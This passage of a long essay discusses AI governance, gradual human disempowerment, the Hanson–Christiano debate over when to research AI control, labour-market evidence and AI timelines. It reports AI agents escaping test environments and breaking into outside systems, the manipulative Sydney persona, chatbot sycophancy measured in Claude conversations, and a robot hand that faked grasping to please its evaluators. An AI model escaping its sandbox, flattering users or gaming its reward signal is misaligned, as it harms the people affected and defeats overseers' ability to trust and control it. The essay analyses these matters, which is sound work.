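No legal system has yet tried this arrangement. For now, lawmakers try to control AI by regulating the companies that build it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers that the European Union's AI Office gained on 2 August 2026 over developers of general-purpose models. The office can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the market.

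The European Commission, which the office is part of, can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding information or access.

These are strong powers, but few people are available to use them. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and says there are even fewer outside experts who could evaluate them. One report he cites recommends at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission also calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where discussion isn't enough.

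Such a case arose almost at once, in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests under the new powers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

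Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and might open formal investigations that month or in January. The law exempts research, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the escapes because they happened during testing. Others think the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their own research properly. If the exemption does cover the escapes, the law is weakest where companies test their newest models, before anyone outside can examine them.

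So far the law has made two of the most powerful AI companies answer questions, which supports Hanson's expectation that outside institutions would restrain them. But it has been slow, and about six months could pass between OpenAI's disclosure of its incident in July and the start of a formal investigation. An economy that doubled every month would grow 64-fold in that time.

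## Institutions that no longer need people

The European Union officials questioning OpenAI and Anthropic are people. Taxpayers ultimately fund their salaries, and voters can remove the politicians they answer to. Hanson's argument requires institutions like the EU to keep serving people after software has taken over almost all jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions would keep serving people they no longer needed. They argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions have served people partly because they depended on them. Governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, companies needed workers and customers, and ideas needed people to spread them. If this is right, the record of rulers, guilds and firms, which all depended on people, is a poor guide to Hanson's scenario.

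### Six claims

The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
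4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AIs may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

All of this could happen without any AI rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues think that today's institutions mostly produce things people want, though not that they are fair. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out that their paper describes a possible future and attaches no probability or date to it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, went further in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, putting the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at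 70 to 80 per cent. That is his personal estimate and can't be derived from the paper's argument.

### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Suppose a president orders the army to fire on a crowd. A law may forbid it, and voters may punish the president at the next election. These are forms of explicit control, which people exercise on purpose. But the soldiers may also refuse to shoot because they have cousins in the crowd. Nobody designed that safeguard, which exists because an army consists of people. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of protection implicit alignment.

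| | Explicit control | What the system needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Buying, boycotting, striking | Workers, and customers with wages to spend |
| State | Voting, protesting, suing | Taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials |
| Culture | Teaching, criticising, moderating content | People to invent ideas and pass them on |

Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a large society without it. Explicit control also partly depends on it. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a court ruling works only if officials carry it out.

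### An economy with few workers

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year. Pay for work makes up about 60 per cent, and that share has hardly changed in over a century. The two figures overlap because one measures spending and the other measures income. So people do most of the buying and get most of their money by working.

Someone who buys a coffee relies on farmers, shippers and a barista who have never thought about her. They serve her because she can pay, and she can usually pay because an employer needs her. If AI does her job better and more cheaply, she may lose that income, and the farmers and shippers would then have less reason to grow and ship what she likes, even though they have nothing against her.

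This could happen during a boom. If an economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60 to 6 per cent, total wages would stay the same. But workers could buy only 6 per cent of what the economy produced, down from 60 per cent, and producers would turn to other customers. If AI companies were also bidding for land and energy, food and housing could become more expensive even as most other things became cheap.

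Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to replace workers with AI. AI is easy to copy, and it is also cheaper to employ than people. Employing people involves income tax, social security contributions and a minimum wage, while using AI involves few comparable costs. Students may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave firms with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate.

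Tom Davidson finds this part of the case unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that when wages disappear, the income goes to the machines' human owners. Even if AIs could earn wages, they are easily copied, so competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. He also doesn't see why competition would lead people to let AIs own anything, since an owner can let an AI run a business with no oversight and still keep the profits.

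Duvenaud answers with a historical comparison. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to factory owners. He thinks the aristocrats even ended up a little poorer. The comparison shows that old owners can miss out on a new source of wealth, but it gives less reason to think that humans as a whole would, since the factory owners were human too. Duvenaud admitted to Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep even a small income for ever.

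On Davidson's account, a few humans would become enormously rich. Most people own little capital, so losing their wages would still mean losing influence.

### A state with few taxpayers

Governments also need people's work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this explains much of what is good about governments. Duvenaud told Wiblin that being needed limits how bad people's lives can get. A state that wants a productive economy and a motivated army has reason to educate its citizens and give them some rights. South Korea and Taiwan were autocracies when they invested in education and the rule of law, and both later became democracies.

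An invented example shows how the incentive could change. Suppose a selfish government collects 100 in revenue, of which 80 comes from taxes on people's work. It could save 5 a year in concessions by closing newspapers and banning protests, but people would then produce a quarter less. It would lose 20 to save 5, so it leaves the newspapers open. If AI companies later provide 95 of the 100, the same crackdown would cost it only 1.25 and still save 5. With these numbers, repression saves the government money once taxes on people's work provide less than 20 per cent of revenue.

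AI could also make crackdowns easier. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. Machines could watch more people and break up protests before they grew. Governments would have other reasons to automate. AI officials might be quicker and less corrupt than human ones, and a country that kept people in these jobs might fall behind its rivals.

Wiblin noticed a tension in this account, since people without jobs would have more time to protest than ever, and AI to help them. Duvenaud agreed, and thought this was why governments would crack down. A state can tolerate some blocked roads while most people are at work, but perhaps not when 30 or 40 per cent of people are free to protest all day.

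### Culture without human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues think of culture as a population of ideas and customs that compete to spread. Some help the people who hold them, as a good recipe does, while others spread at their expense. But so far, even harmful ideas have needed living people to pass them on. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade having children, once had thousands of members and now have almost none.

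If AIs can invent, spread and respond to ideas, an idea could be ruinous for people and still thrive. A mostly harmless example is from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

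Kulveit and colleagues cite a related warning from Hanson, who wrote in essays from 2023 and 2024 that culture is already drifting in harmful directions because the pressures that used to weed out bad customs have weakened.

Davidson agrees that human culture has so far had to keep people productive, and that AI would remove this limit. He still expects people to have the final say over culture, because they will be the audience and will have the money. He thinks people harmed by AI content will visibly do badly, others will copy those who are flourishing, and an ideology that favours human extinction will struggle to find an audience. This is plausible for harms that show quickly, but less reassuring for harmful habits that feel good for decades, or if most people have little money left to spend.

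*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first in the chain, arguing that culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It also treats the danger as already proven, claiming that social media algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections. The work it cites for this dates from 2014, too early to have measured most of the effects the paper describes.

### When one system has to rescue another

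A healthy institution might correct a failing one, as governments already do when they regulate markets, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution's influence over another can also be harmful. For example, tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking.

Paying people who lose their jobs to AI can also leave them with less political power. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a monthly income. This solves the economic problem, but the government now gets its money from AI companies instead of citizens, who rely on it for their income. If it later ignores what they want, they can't put pressure on it by refusing to pay taxes, and it can threaten to stop their payments.

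Duvenaud thinks such payments would also set people against each other. People can earn more by making something useful without anyone else losing, but if everyone lived on shares of a fixed sum, one person could gain only at others' expense. People would then have a reason to want their neighbours to have less political influence. He compared them to baby birds cheeping for the same food. The sum needn't be fixed, though, and he accepted that people could still gain by campaigning together for a larger one.

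To avoid dependence on government benefits, Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone a sum of money once, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. A person who received $500,000 and earned 5 per cent a year above inflation would have $25,000 a year without asking the government again. She would still rely on courts to protect her investments, but abolishing property rights is a more drastic step than trimming a benefit in the annual budget.

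### Why obedient AIs might not be enough

In a world where engineers have solved alignment, every AI honestly serves its user. A woman runs a call centre with 200 staff. Her AI tells her, correctly, that a rival has automated and that she will be bankrupt within a year unless she does the same. Her staff's AIs tell them, correctly, that no other call centre is hiring. The finance minister's AI reports that income tax receipts are falling and recommends closer relations with the AI companies.

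Each AI has given its user good advice, but 200 people have lost their bargaining power, and the minister has less reason to care what they think. As in Critch's production web, competition causes this harm without anyone intending it.

Alignment could even remove a safeguard, because robot police aligned to obey their commander perfectly would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Davidson proposes giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues also recommend developing such AIs. The call centre workers would then have AI that could do the work of first-rate lawyers, negotiators and campaign managers. This would help most while the workers still had votes, savings or skills to bargain with.

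### Do states look after people because they need them?

Countries that depend on oil income offer a partial test. Political scientists call them rentier states because their governments rely more on income from a resource than on taxes. Kulveit and colleagues observe that such governments can pay to keep the elite and the army loyal, and that citizens who pay no tax tend to participate less in politics.

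*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is badly overstated for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money pays for free schools and hospitals and most citizens are far from destitute, though they cannot vote out their rulers. These two countries support a milder forecast: a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still keep them comfortable but gives them little say.

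Norway is more encouraging. It exports a lot of oil and is still a democracy with generous public services. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and most Norwegians work and pay tax. Today's democracies would also enter an AI economy with strong institutions already in place. But their governments would then stop needing human soldiers, police and officials, whom every oil state, including Norway, has needed so far.

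Welfare states are harder for the theory to explain. Some people with severe disabilities will never work, pay tax or serve in an army, and they are too few to decide elections. Yet rich democracies spend large sums on their care. Compassion and law explain this spending better than the state's need for these people does. But these protections can fail. Nazi Germany murdered more than 200,000 disabled people, whom its propaganda had portrayed as a burden on the nation.

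Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Caribbean plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them with extreme cruelty. Being needed protects people mainly when they can withhold what others need.

Dependence is one of several reasons states look after their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues probably give it too much weight. But their argument doesn't require it to be the only reason. Compassion and law now protect small groups, and a large working majority pays for that protection. In Hanson's scenario, they would have to protect nearly everyone, with much less help from self-interest.

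### Would people notice?

Davidson thinks that at least the people in charge would keep power. If alignment works, each of them can ask a truthful and extremely capable AI adviser where events are heading, and none of them wants to lose power. Only a few dozen people lead the most powerful states and AI companies, so they should be able to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite solving alignment is ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in a few human hands.

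Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined a world with about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of firms that adapt their models for customers. People prefer AIs that flatter them, so companies gradually stop selling ones that give unwelcome warnings, and come to believe their own advertising. The AIs don't seek power, but they divert more than 99 per cent of the resources they handle to worthless projects. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because AIs would have to be truthful wherever people could check them, and he thought that habit might carry over to work people couldn't check.

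*Who's in Charge?*, which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, provides some evidence about whether people prefer AIs that flatter them. It used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Most often, the AI agreed too eagerly with something the user already believed, and it invented false information much less often.

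The researchers found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In another 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report a regret. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those on software.

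In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of approving ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. This fits Davidson's story about flattery, since a company that simply gave customers what they rated highly might make its AI less truthful.

But in a further test, the share of disempowering answers changed little when the researchers used a preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers. A preference model is an AI that predicts which answers people will like, and companies train chatbots partly with one. The study covers one company's product and looks at conversations one at a time, so it can't show whether a society is losing its ability to notice what is happening to it.

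### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict. All the feedback loops they describe push in the same direction, so each loss of influence makes the next one easier. Real societies also have negative feedback, where a change triggers reactions that counter it. People who lose their jobs get angry, organise, and demand limits on the technology.

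English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička expects more resistance of this kind, because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to respond differently, which makes a uniform worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely. He uses the term "social singularity" for a society reacting to the expected arrival of very advanced AI strongly enough to redirect the technology before it arrives. Warnings about disempowerment could help prevent it by prompting such a reaction.

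This is a gap in the paper, though Jedlička exaggerates it. Kulveit and colleagues do expect people to use the state and public opinion to protect their jobs. They think companies will use their growing wealth to push back harder, but neither they nor Jedlička estimates which force is stronger. Jedlička's own examples are mixed. The machine-breakers lost, and he accepts that a revolt can strengthen the existing order if the authorities crush it. He also accepts that the drift could continue for a long time before any unrest began.

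The delay matters because a strike costs an employer nothing once machines can do the strikers' work, so resistance is much more likely to succeed if it comes early. Resistance can be useful without stopping AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes depending on AI from being permanently disempowered, which happens only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining influence. By that test, a movement that kept elections and courts under human control would have achieved a great deal, even if it saved no jobs.

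Duvenaud is pessimistic about elections. He expects every candidate to promise to protect human jobs and then find that competition with other countries makes the promise impossible to keep. When a government thinks something is important enough, he says, voters don't get to decide it, just as nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

Americans did get to vote on data centres, the buildings that house the chips AI runs on. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news organisation Capital B.

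These votes are good evidence against the idea that people will watch passively. Voters organised against a rich industry and beat it long before AI had taken most jobs. But opponents mainly cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and a company could address many of those complaints by paying for its own power supply and using less water. Campaigners are also more likely to get a measure on the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the results don't represent the whole country.

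Turning away data centres may have little effect on AI itself. A town that does so can still use AI that runs elsewhere, and its employers can still replace staff with it. If enough places refuse, building will become slower and more expensive, which would be the kind of negative feedback Jedlička describes. Duvenaud's prediction will face a harder test if a national government decides it needs the data centres to compete with China and tries to overrule the towns.

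### What has happened to work so far

The best close study of how workplaces delegate to AI gives little sign that companies have lost control. Armstrong and Shah (2026) interviewed managers, engineers and workers at more than 20 companies in healthcare, finance, retail and manufacturing for *Humans in the Loop*. Where companies introduced generative AI, workers increasingly supervised work they used to do themselves. A customer service worker, for instance, might monitor a chatbot's conversations.

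Companies differed widely in how they used the technology, and the researchers found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. They concluded that employers still have a lot of choice. One company used a language model to sort customers' questions but had a simpler program send fixed replies, because nobody could predict exactly what the model would write. Companies this cautious are supposed to lose out to their competitors, but there have been only a few years for that to happen.

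The study is limited evidence about what comes next. Most of the companies were large, Google helped fund the work, and AI agents appeared only near the end of the research. Armstrong and Shah judged agents a small step beyond older office automation, but agents have improved a great deal since. Supervision may also become weaker than it looks. EconoTimes describes an August 2026 paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions will stop paying attention, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. The paper doesn't measure how often either happens.

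Evidence on whether AI is reducing employment is mixed. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment in those occupations had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

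AI may not have caused all of the decline, even where exposed jobs did worse. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring for exposed entry-level jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Nearly half of a 16 per cent decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and his colleagues think companies could hardly have automated so many jobs so quickly, and blame rising interest rates and cuts at technology firms that had overhired during the pandemic.

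Companies have not reported large gains either. Columbia SIPA (2026) cites a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta in which firms estimated that AI contributed 1.8 per cent to their productivity in 2025. The models available in 2025 were much weaker than today's, so this figure is a poor guide to 2027.

Forecasts are far more dramatic than these measurements. According to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026), another group at MIT expects that by 2029 AI could complete most of the work tasks the group studied 80 to 95 per cent of the time, though only to a minimally acceptable standard. A firm may need better work, and may take years to reorganise around AI.

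None of these studies tracks labour's share of national income, the figure that matters most to the economic part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues would also like statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately and count how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Wages alone could mislead, because in a simple model in the paper they rise at first, as AI takes over some tasks and makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before AI can do everything. Workers in that economy would see their pay rise for years before they lost their bargaining power.

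## Whether to do the research now or later

Someone could accept every warning about agency costs, shared blind spots and unneeded workers and still think it is too early to act on them, because the size of a danger doesn't determine when to work on it. A coastal town that expects to flood in 2150 has a serious problem but may not need to build a sea wall this year.

People interviewed by AI Impacts in 2019 disagreed about whether to start the research right away. Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 per cent, according to Rohin Shah, who gave one of the interviews and summarised four. Shah called this relatively optimistic, but Christiano still wanted people to start at once, because so few were working on the problem that a concerted effort might halve the loss. Hanson said AI would "certainly at some point" deserve a fair amount of effort,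 and objected mainly to starting so early. Asya Bergal (2019), one of his interviewers, thought much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI came from how far away he expected it to be.

### Why Hanson would wait

Hanson's main reason is that people learn little by studying systems they can't yet describe. In *An Outside View of AI Control*, he wrote that people sometimes invent methods of control in the abstract and sometimes on small test versions, but mostly after seeing how real systems behave. In 2019 he asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 working on nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. Any field they founded would have been about nine centuries early. When engineers plan for accidents that have never happened, such as two parts of a nuclear plant failing together, they start from a detailed design, which nobody had for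 advanced AI.

Hanson also expected warnings. Most car crashes are small and local, so people could wait for them to happen and learn from them. He allowed for exceptions, such as weapons that rival countries would do better to agree never to build, but doubted that AI would bring many such problems.

His second reason is that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later, as he argued in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a June 2022 post on Overcoming Bias. He was puzzled that so many researchers rejected Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff scenario but still treated early work as urgent.

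Anyone who wanted to act sooner could improve the general institutions people use to control things. Hanson's example was futarchy, his proposed form of government. Under futarchy, voters choose a measure of national welfare, and traders in betting markets estimate how high it would be with and without each proposed policy. The government adopts a policy if the estimate is higher with it than without it.

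Better institutions would help with many problems besides AI. But futarchy depends on conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if someone took a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear how well they do on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Futarchy also faces Christiano's problem of easily measured goals, because voters would need a measure that still tracked their welfare after clever AIs had spent years trying to raise it.

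Hanson always wanted some researchers on the problem, since somebody has to keep asking whether it is time to start. He thought ten people might be enough and a hundred probably were. He was more bothered that the few people who think seriously about the future gave so much of their attention to AI risk. He also feared a "crying wolf" effect. For example, enthusiasts have said for fifty years that it is time for space colonies, and people may ignore them when it finally is.

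He suggested a tracking system to show when the time had come. It could use a US database in which people rate how automated about 800 kinds of job are, from one to five. The factors that predicted automation had hardly changed in twenty years. But the warning would come late if AI learned to do AI research before it learned to do most other jobs.

### What saving would buy

Suppose a donor can pay for 100 units of research now, or invest the money at 5 per cent a year above inflation. If advanced AI is a hundred years away, her savings will pay for

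100 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,150 units

just before it arrives. If it is five years away, they will pay for only

100 × 1.05⁵ ≈ 128 units.

Early research would have to do more than 131 times as much good per unit as late research to be the better choice in the first case, but only 28 per cent more in the second.

Over five years, then, interest hardly matters, and the case for waiting depends on how much researchers would learn in the meantime. If late research were twice as useful because people could study the real systems, the 128 units would be as useful as 256 units today, and waiting might still be the donor's better choice.

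Higher returns would also help her. At 30 per cent a year, her 100 units would grow to about 371 in five years. But AI may not raise returns much until it can do nearly everything. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Humans improve slowly, so tasks that only they can do hold back the rest, however well machines do everything else. Jones, a Stanford economist who has since taken leave to work for Anthropic, notes that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. He thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent, but only once AI has automated almost all the weak links.

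In Hanson's scenario, the big returns come even later. If the economy doubled every month and the donor's savings kept pace, they would grow 4,096-fold in a year, far more than in a century at 5 per cent. But by then software would already run the economy, and she would be paying for research on controlling systems that people already depended on. She would also need the courts to keep recognising her savings.

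Hanson's own forecast also casts doubt on the century of steady interest. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, another post on Overcoming Bias, he expects the world's population to peak in perhaps thirty years and innovation then to "grind to a halt", possibly for centuries, unless cheap human-level AI comes first. A shrinking economy is unlikely to pay 5 per cent a year, and it would produce few new systems to learn from.

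### What money can't buy later

Some research takes years no matter how large the budget is. A study of whether people lose their skills after supervising an AI for ten years takes ten years. Training a researcher also takes several years, as does negotiating a treaty.

Even problems that people can solve by thought alone may take a long time. Christiano told AI Impacts that researchers usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within about ten years or prove it impossible. Ten years would be too long if advanced AI is five years away. Shah agreed with Christiano about clean problems but doubted that alignment was one, because nobody can state it without vague phrases such as "trying to do something". He thought a messier problem might take longer.

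Entrenchment is another reason to start early. People build on a design until it becomes very hard to change. The early designers of email included no reliable check on who had sent a message, and forged emails are still a nuisance decades later. Hanson himself called entrenchment the main reason improvements become harder to make over time, though he thought people could still make very difficult changes if control mattered enough.

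Christiano was less worried about entrenchment. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk*, he predicted that output over the next hundred years would greatly exceed all previous output, so new designs would soon catch up with old ones even if they received only a small share of the effort. Hanson replied that larger and more complex systems usually suffer more from entrenchment. Hanson's view of entrenchment therefore supports Christiano's conclusion that the research should begin early, while Christiano's view supports Hanson's conclusion that it can wait.

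Christiano's own argument for urgency was that AI might lock in whichever values were influential when it arrived. He thought the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on the world today. One reason is that the rich have had to leave their property to heirs and managers with values of their own. An owner who could build a machine that shared her values exactly could leave it in charge of her fortune forever. If most owners did this, the distribution of influence soon after AI arrived might last a very long time.

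Hanson doubted that any complex system could preserve values so well, because many of its parts affect what it does and nobody can isolate the few that hold its "values". He added that even if values did lock in, people could save money now and buy influence when it came up for sale.

But a saver's share of influence grows only if other owners save less, and Christiano expected the most patient owners to end up with most of the resources. The plan also requires willing sellers, and an AI that had taken control of an army would have little reason to sell it.

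The economist Roger Myerson worries more about power than about values. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he warns that AI could concentrate power worldwide and undermine political institutions unless people strengthen the local foundations of those institutions. He agrees with Hanson that general institutions deserve attention, but he wants people to study the possible harms now because they might otherwise discover them too late to prevent them.

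Competition could also leave little time for research later. A company whose rivals are a few weeks behind loses its lead if it stops for a year to study a worrying result. Shah was less concerned about racing than most researchers, because a company that goes slightly faster gains a little power but slightly raises the chance that everyone dies, including its own staff. This should restrain companies that agree about the danger. He said he would worry more if the danger were real but some companies did not believe in it.

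### How soon advanced AI might arrive

Hanson's estimates have varied. In his 2017 post he estimated "several centuries", but in 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated article written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were news, he gave a median of roughly 2150. He was "pretty sure" human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years, and offered to bet on it.

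He had personal reasons for caution. In 1983 he read about some dramatic AI demonstrations, left his physics course and went to Silicon Valley, where he spent nine years in AI research. He later concluded that equally impressive demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. Researchers tend to guess confidently when asked about AI in general, so he preferred to ask how far their own specialty had come in twenty years, which makes them think of the obstacles still in the way.

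Hanson returned to the subject in February 2026 in *AI is Acceleration*, where he wrote that recent events had taught us little, and that most issues people have with AI are really issues with the future, which AI might bring about sooner. He concluded that there was less point in thinking about AI in particular. When a reader questioned the timing, he replied in a comment on Overcoming Bias that he had made no claim about when AI would reach human level, so he neither repeated nor withdrew his estimate of 2150 in the post. But how soon these issues arrive matters for deciding when to start work, since a problem that people could have handled over a century may be unmanageable in ten years.

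Other forecasters now expect much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI development. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month, in *"I was seriously wrong"*, that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

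Ege Erdil is more sceptical, and his median for full automation is 2040, according to Patel. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who debated Erdil in November, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent, while Erdil puts it at 20 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin that his median estimate of the deadline for solving alignment was 2038, but that he couldn't rule out a deadline within the next nine months.

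| Forecast | Event | Date | 100 units saved from 2026 at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best AI researchers | 2027 | 105 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | about 2028 | 110 |
| Ord | Deadline for alignment | median 2038 | 180 |
| Erdil | Full automation | median 2040 | 198 |
| Hanson | Human-level AI | median about 2150 | about 42,400 |

These events differ, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. Ord thinks a brilliant new AI might resemble a brilliant new graduate, and might need from six months to twenty years to match senior staff, depending on the job. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, similarly argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Hanson's scenario could therefore begin long after AI becomes capable of doing almost all jobs. But research on control has to be ready by the time AI becomes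 that capable if such systems can cause trouble before employers have found a use for them.

The forecasts have also changed by large amounts within months, which suggests that nobody has a good idea of when automated researchers will arrive. Before November, even the AI Futures Project member who expected them soonest gave only a 50% chance that they would arrive before 2029. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) introduced the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* with a reminder that the group's dates would move "in both directions".

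Recent forecasts, however, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. The best models reached 94 per cent by September.

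This doesn't refute a median of 2150, because there are still many jobs that software doesn't do. But Hanson told AI Impacts that he had no objection to Christiano's research strategies if human-level AI was likely within twenty years and would come from techniques like those of 2019. Erdil, the sceptic in the debate, has a median fourteen years away. Hanson also calculated that if AI could arrive suddenly in any year, with an average wait of two centuries, the chance of its coming next year would be half a per cent, and he said that even this would be a reason to do something. Erdil's 20 per cent before 2029 is about 10 per cent a year, twenty times as high. If these forecasts are anywhere near right, the financial argument for waiting is now weak.

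### Whether early research has paid

At least one early method has been very useful. In June 2017, four months before Hanson's post, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and the robot trained on those predictions. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 answers, which took less than an hour of human work, even though nobody had written a formula for a backflip.

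In 2022 OpenAI used a version of this method to teach language models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which came out later that year, also relied on the method and made it famous. The method had been developed five years earlier, more than a century before Hanson's median date for human-level AI.

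Hanson could fairly answer that the researchers had worked on small real systems, not in the abstract. The method also left Christiano's deeper problem unsolved. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Today's chatbots flatter their users for much the same reason. Because the method made chatbots much more useful, it also probably attracted investment that shortened the time left for other safety research.

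Christiano's second idea, which Bergal described to Hanson in 2019, was for people to use a combination of smart AIs to check a slightly smarter one, then use that one to help check the next. Developers now often use AI to judge the work of other AI, but nobody has shown that the whole chain can still be trusted when it reaches systems far smarter than people.

More abstract work has a weaker record. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, studied the theory of safe AI for many years before language models became useful. In *The Problem*, its researchers Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) now expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current technical understanding. This doesn't prove that theory is useless, since Christiano thought early failures were weak evidence of how hard a problem was. Still, the record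 so far fits Hanson's view of how people invent methods of control better than his view of when they should begin, because researchers could learn from small, imperfect systems well before anything like his scenario arrived.

### Leaving the work to AI researchers

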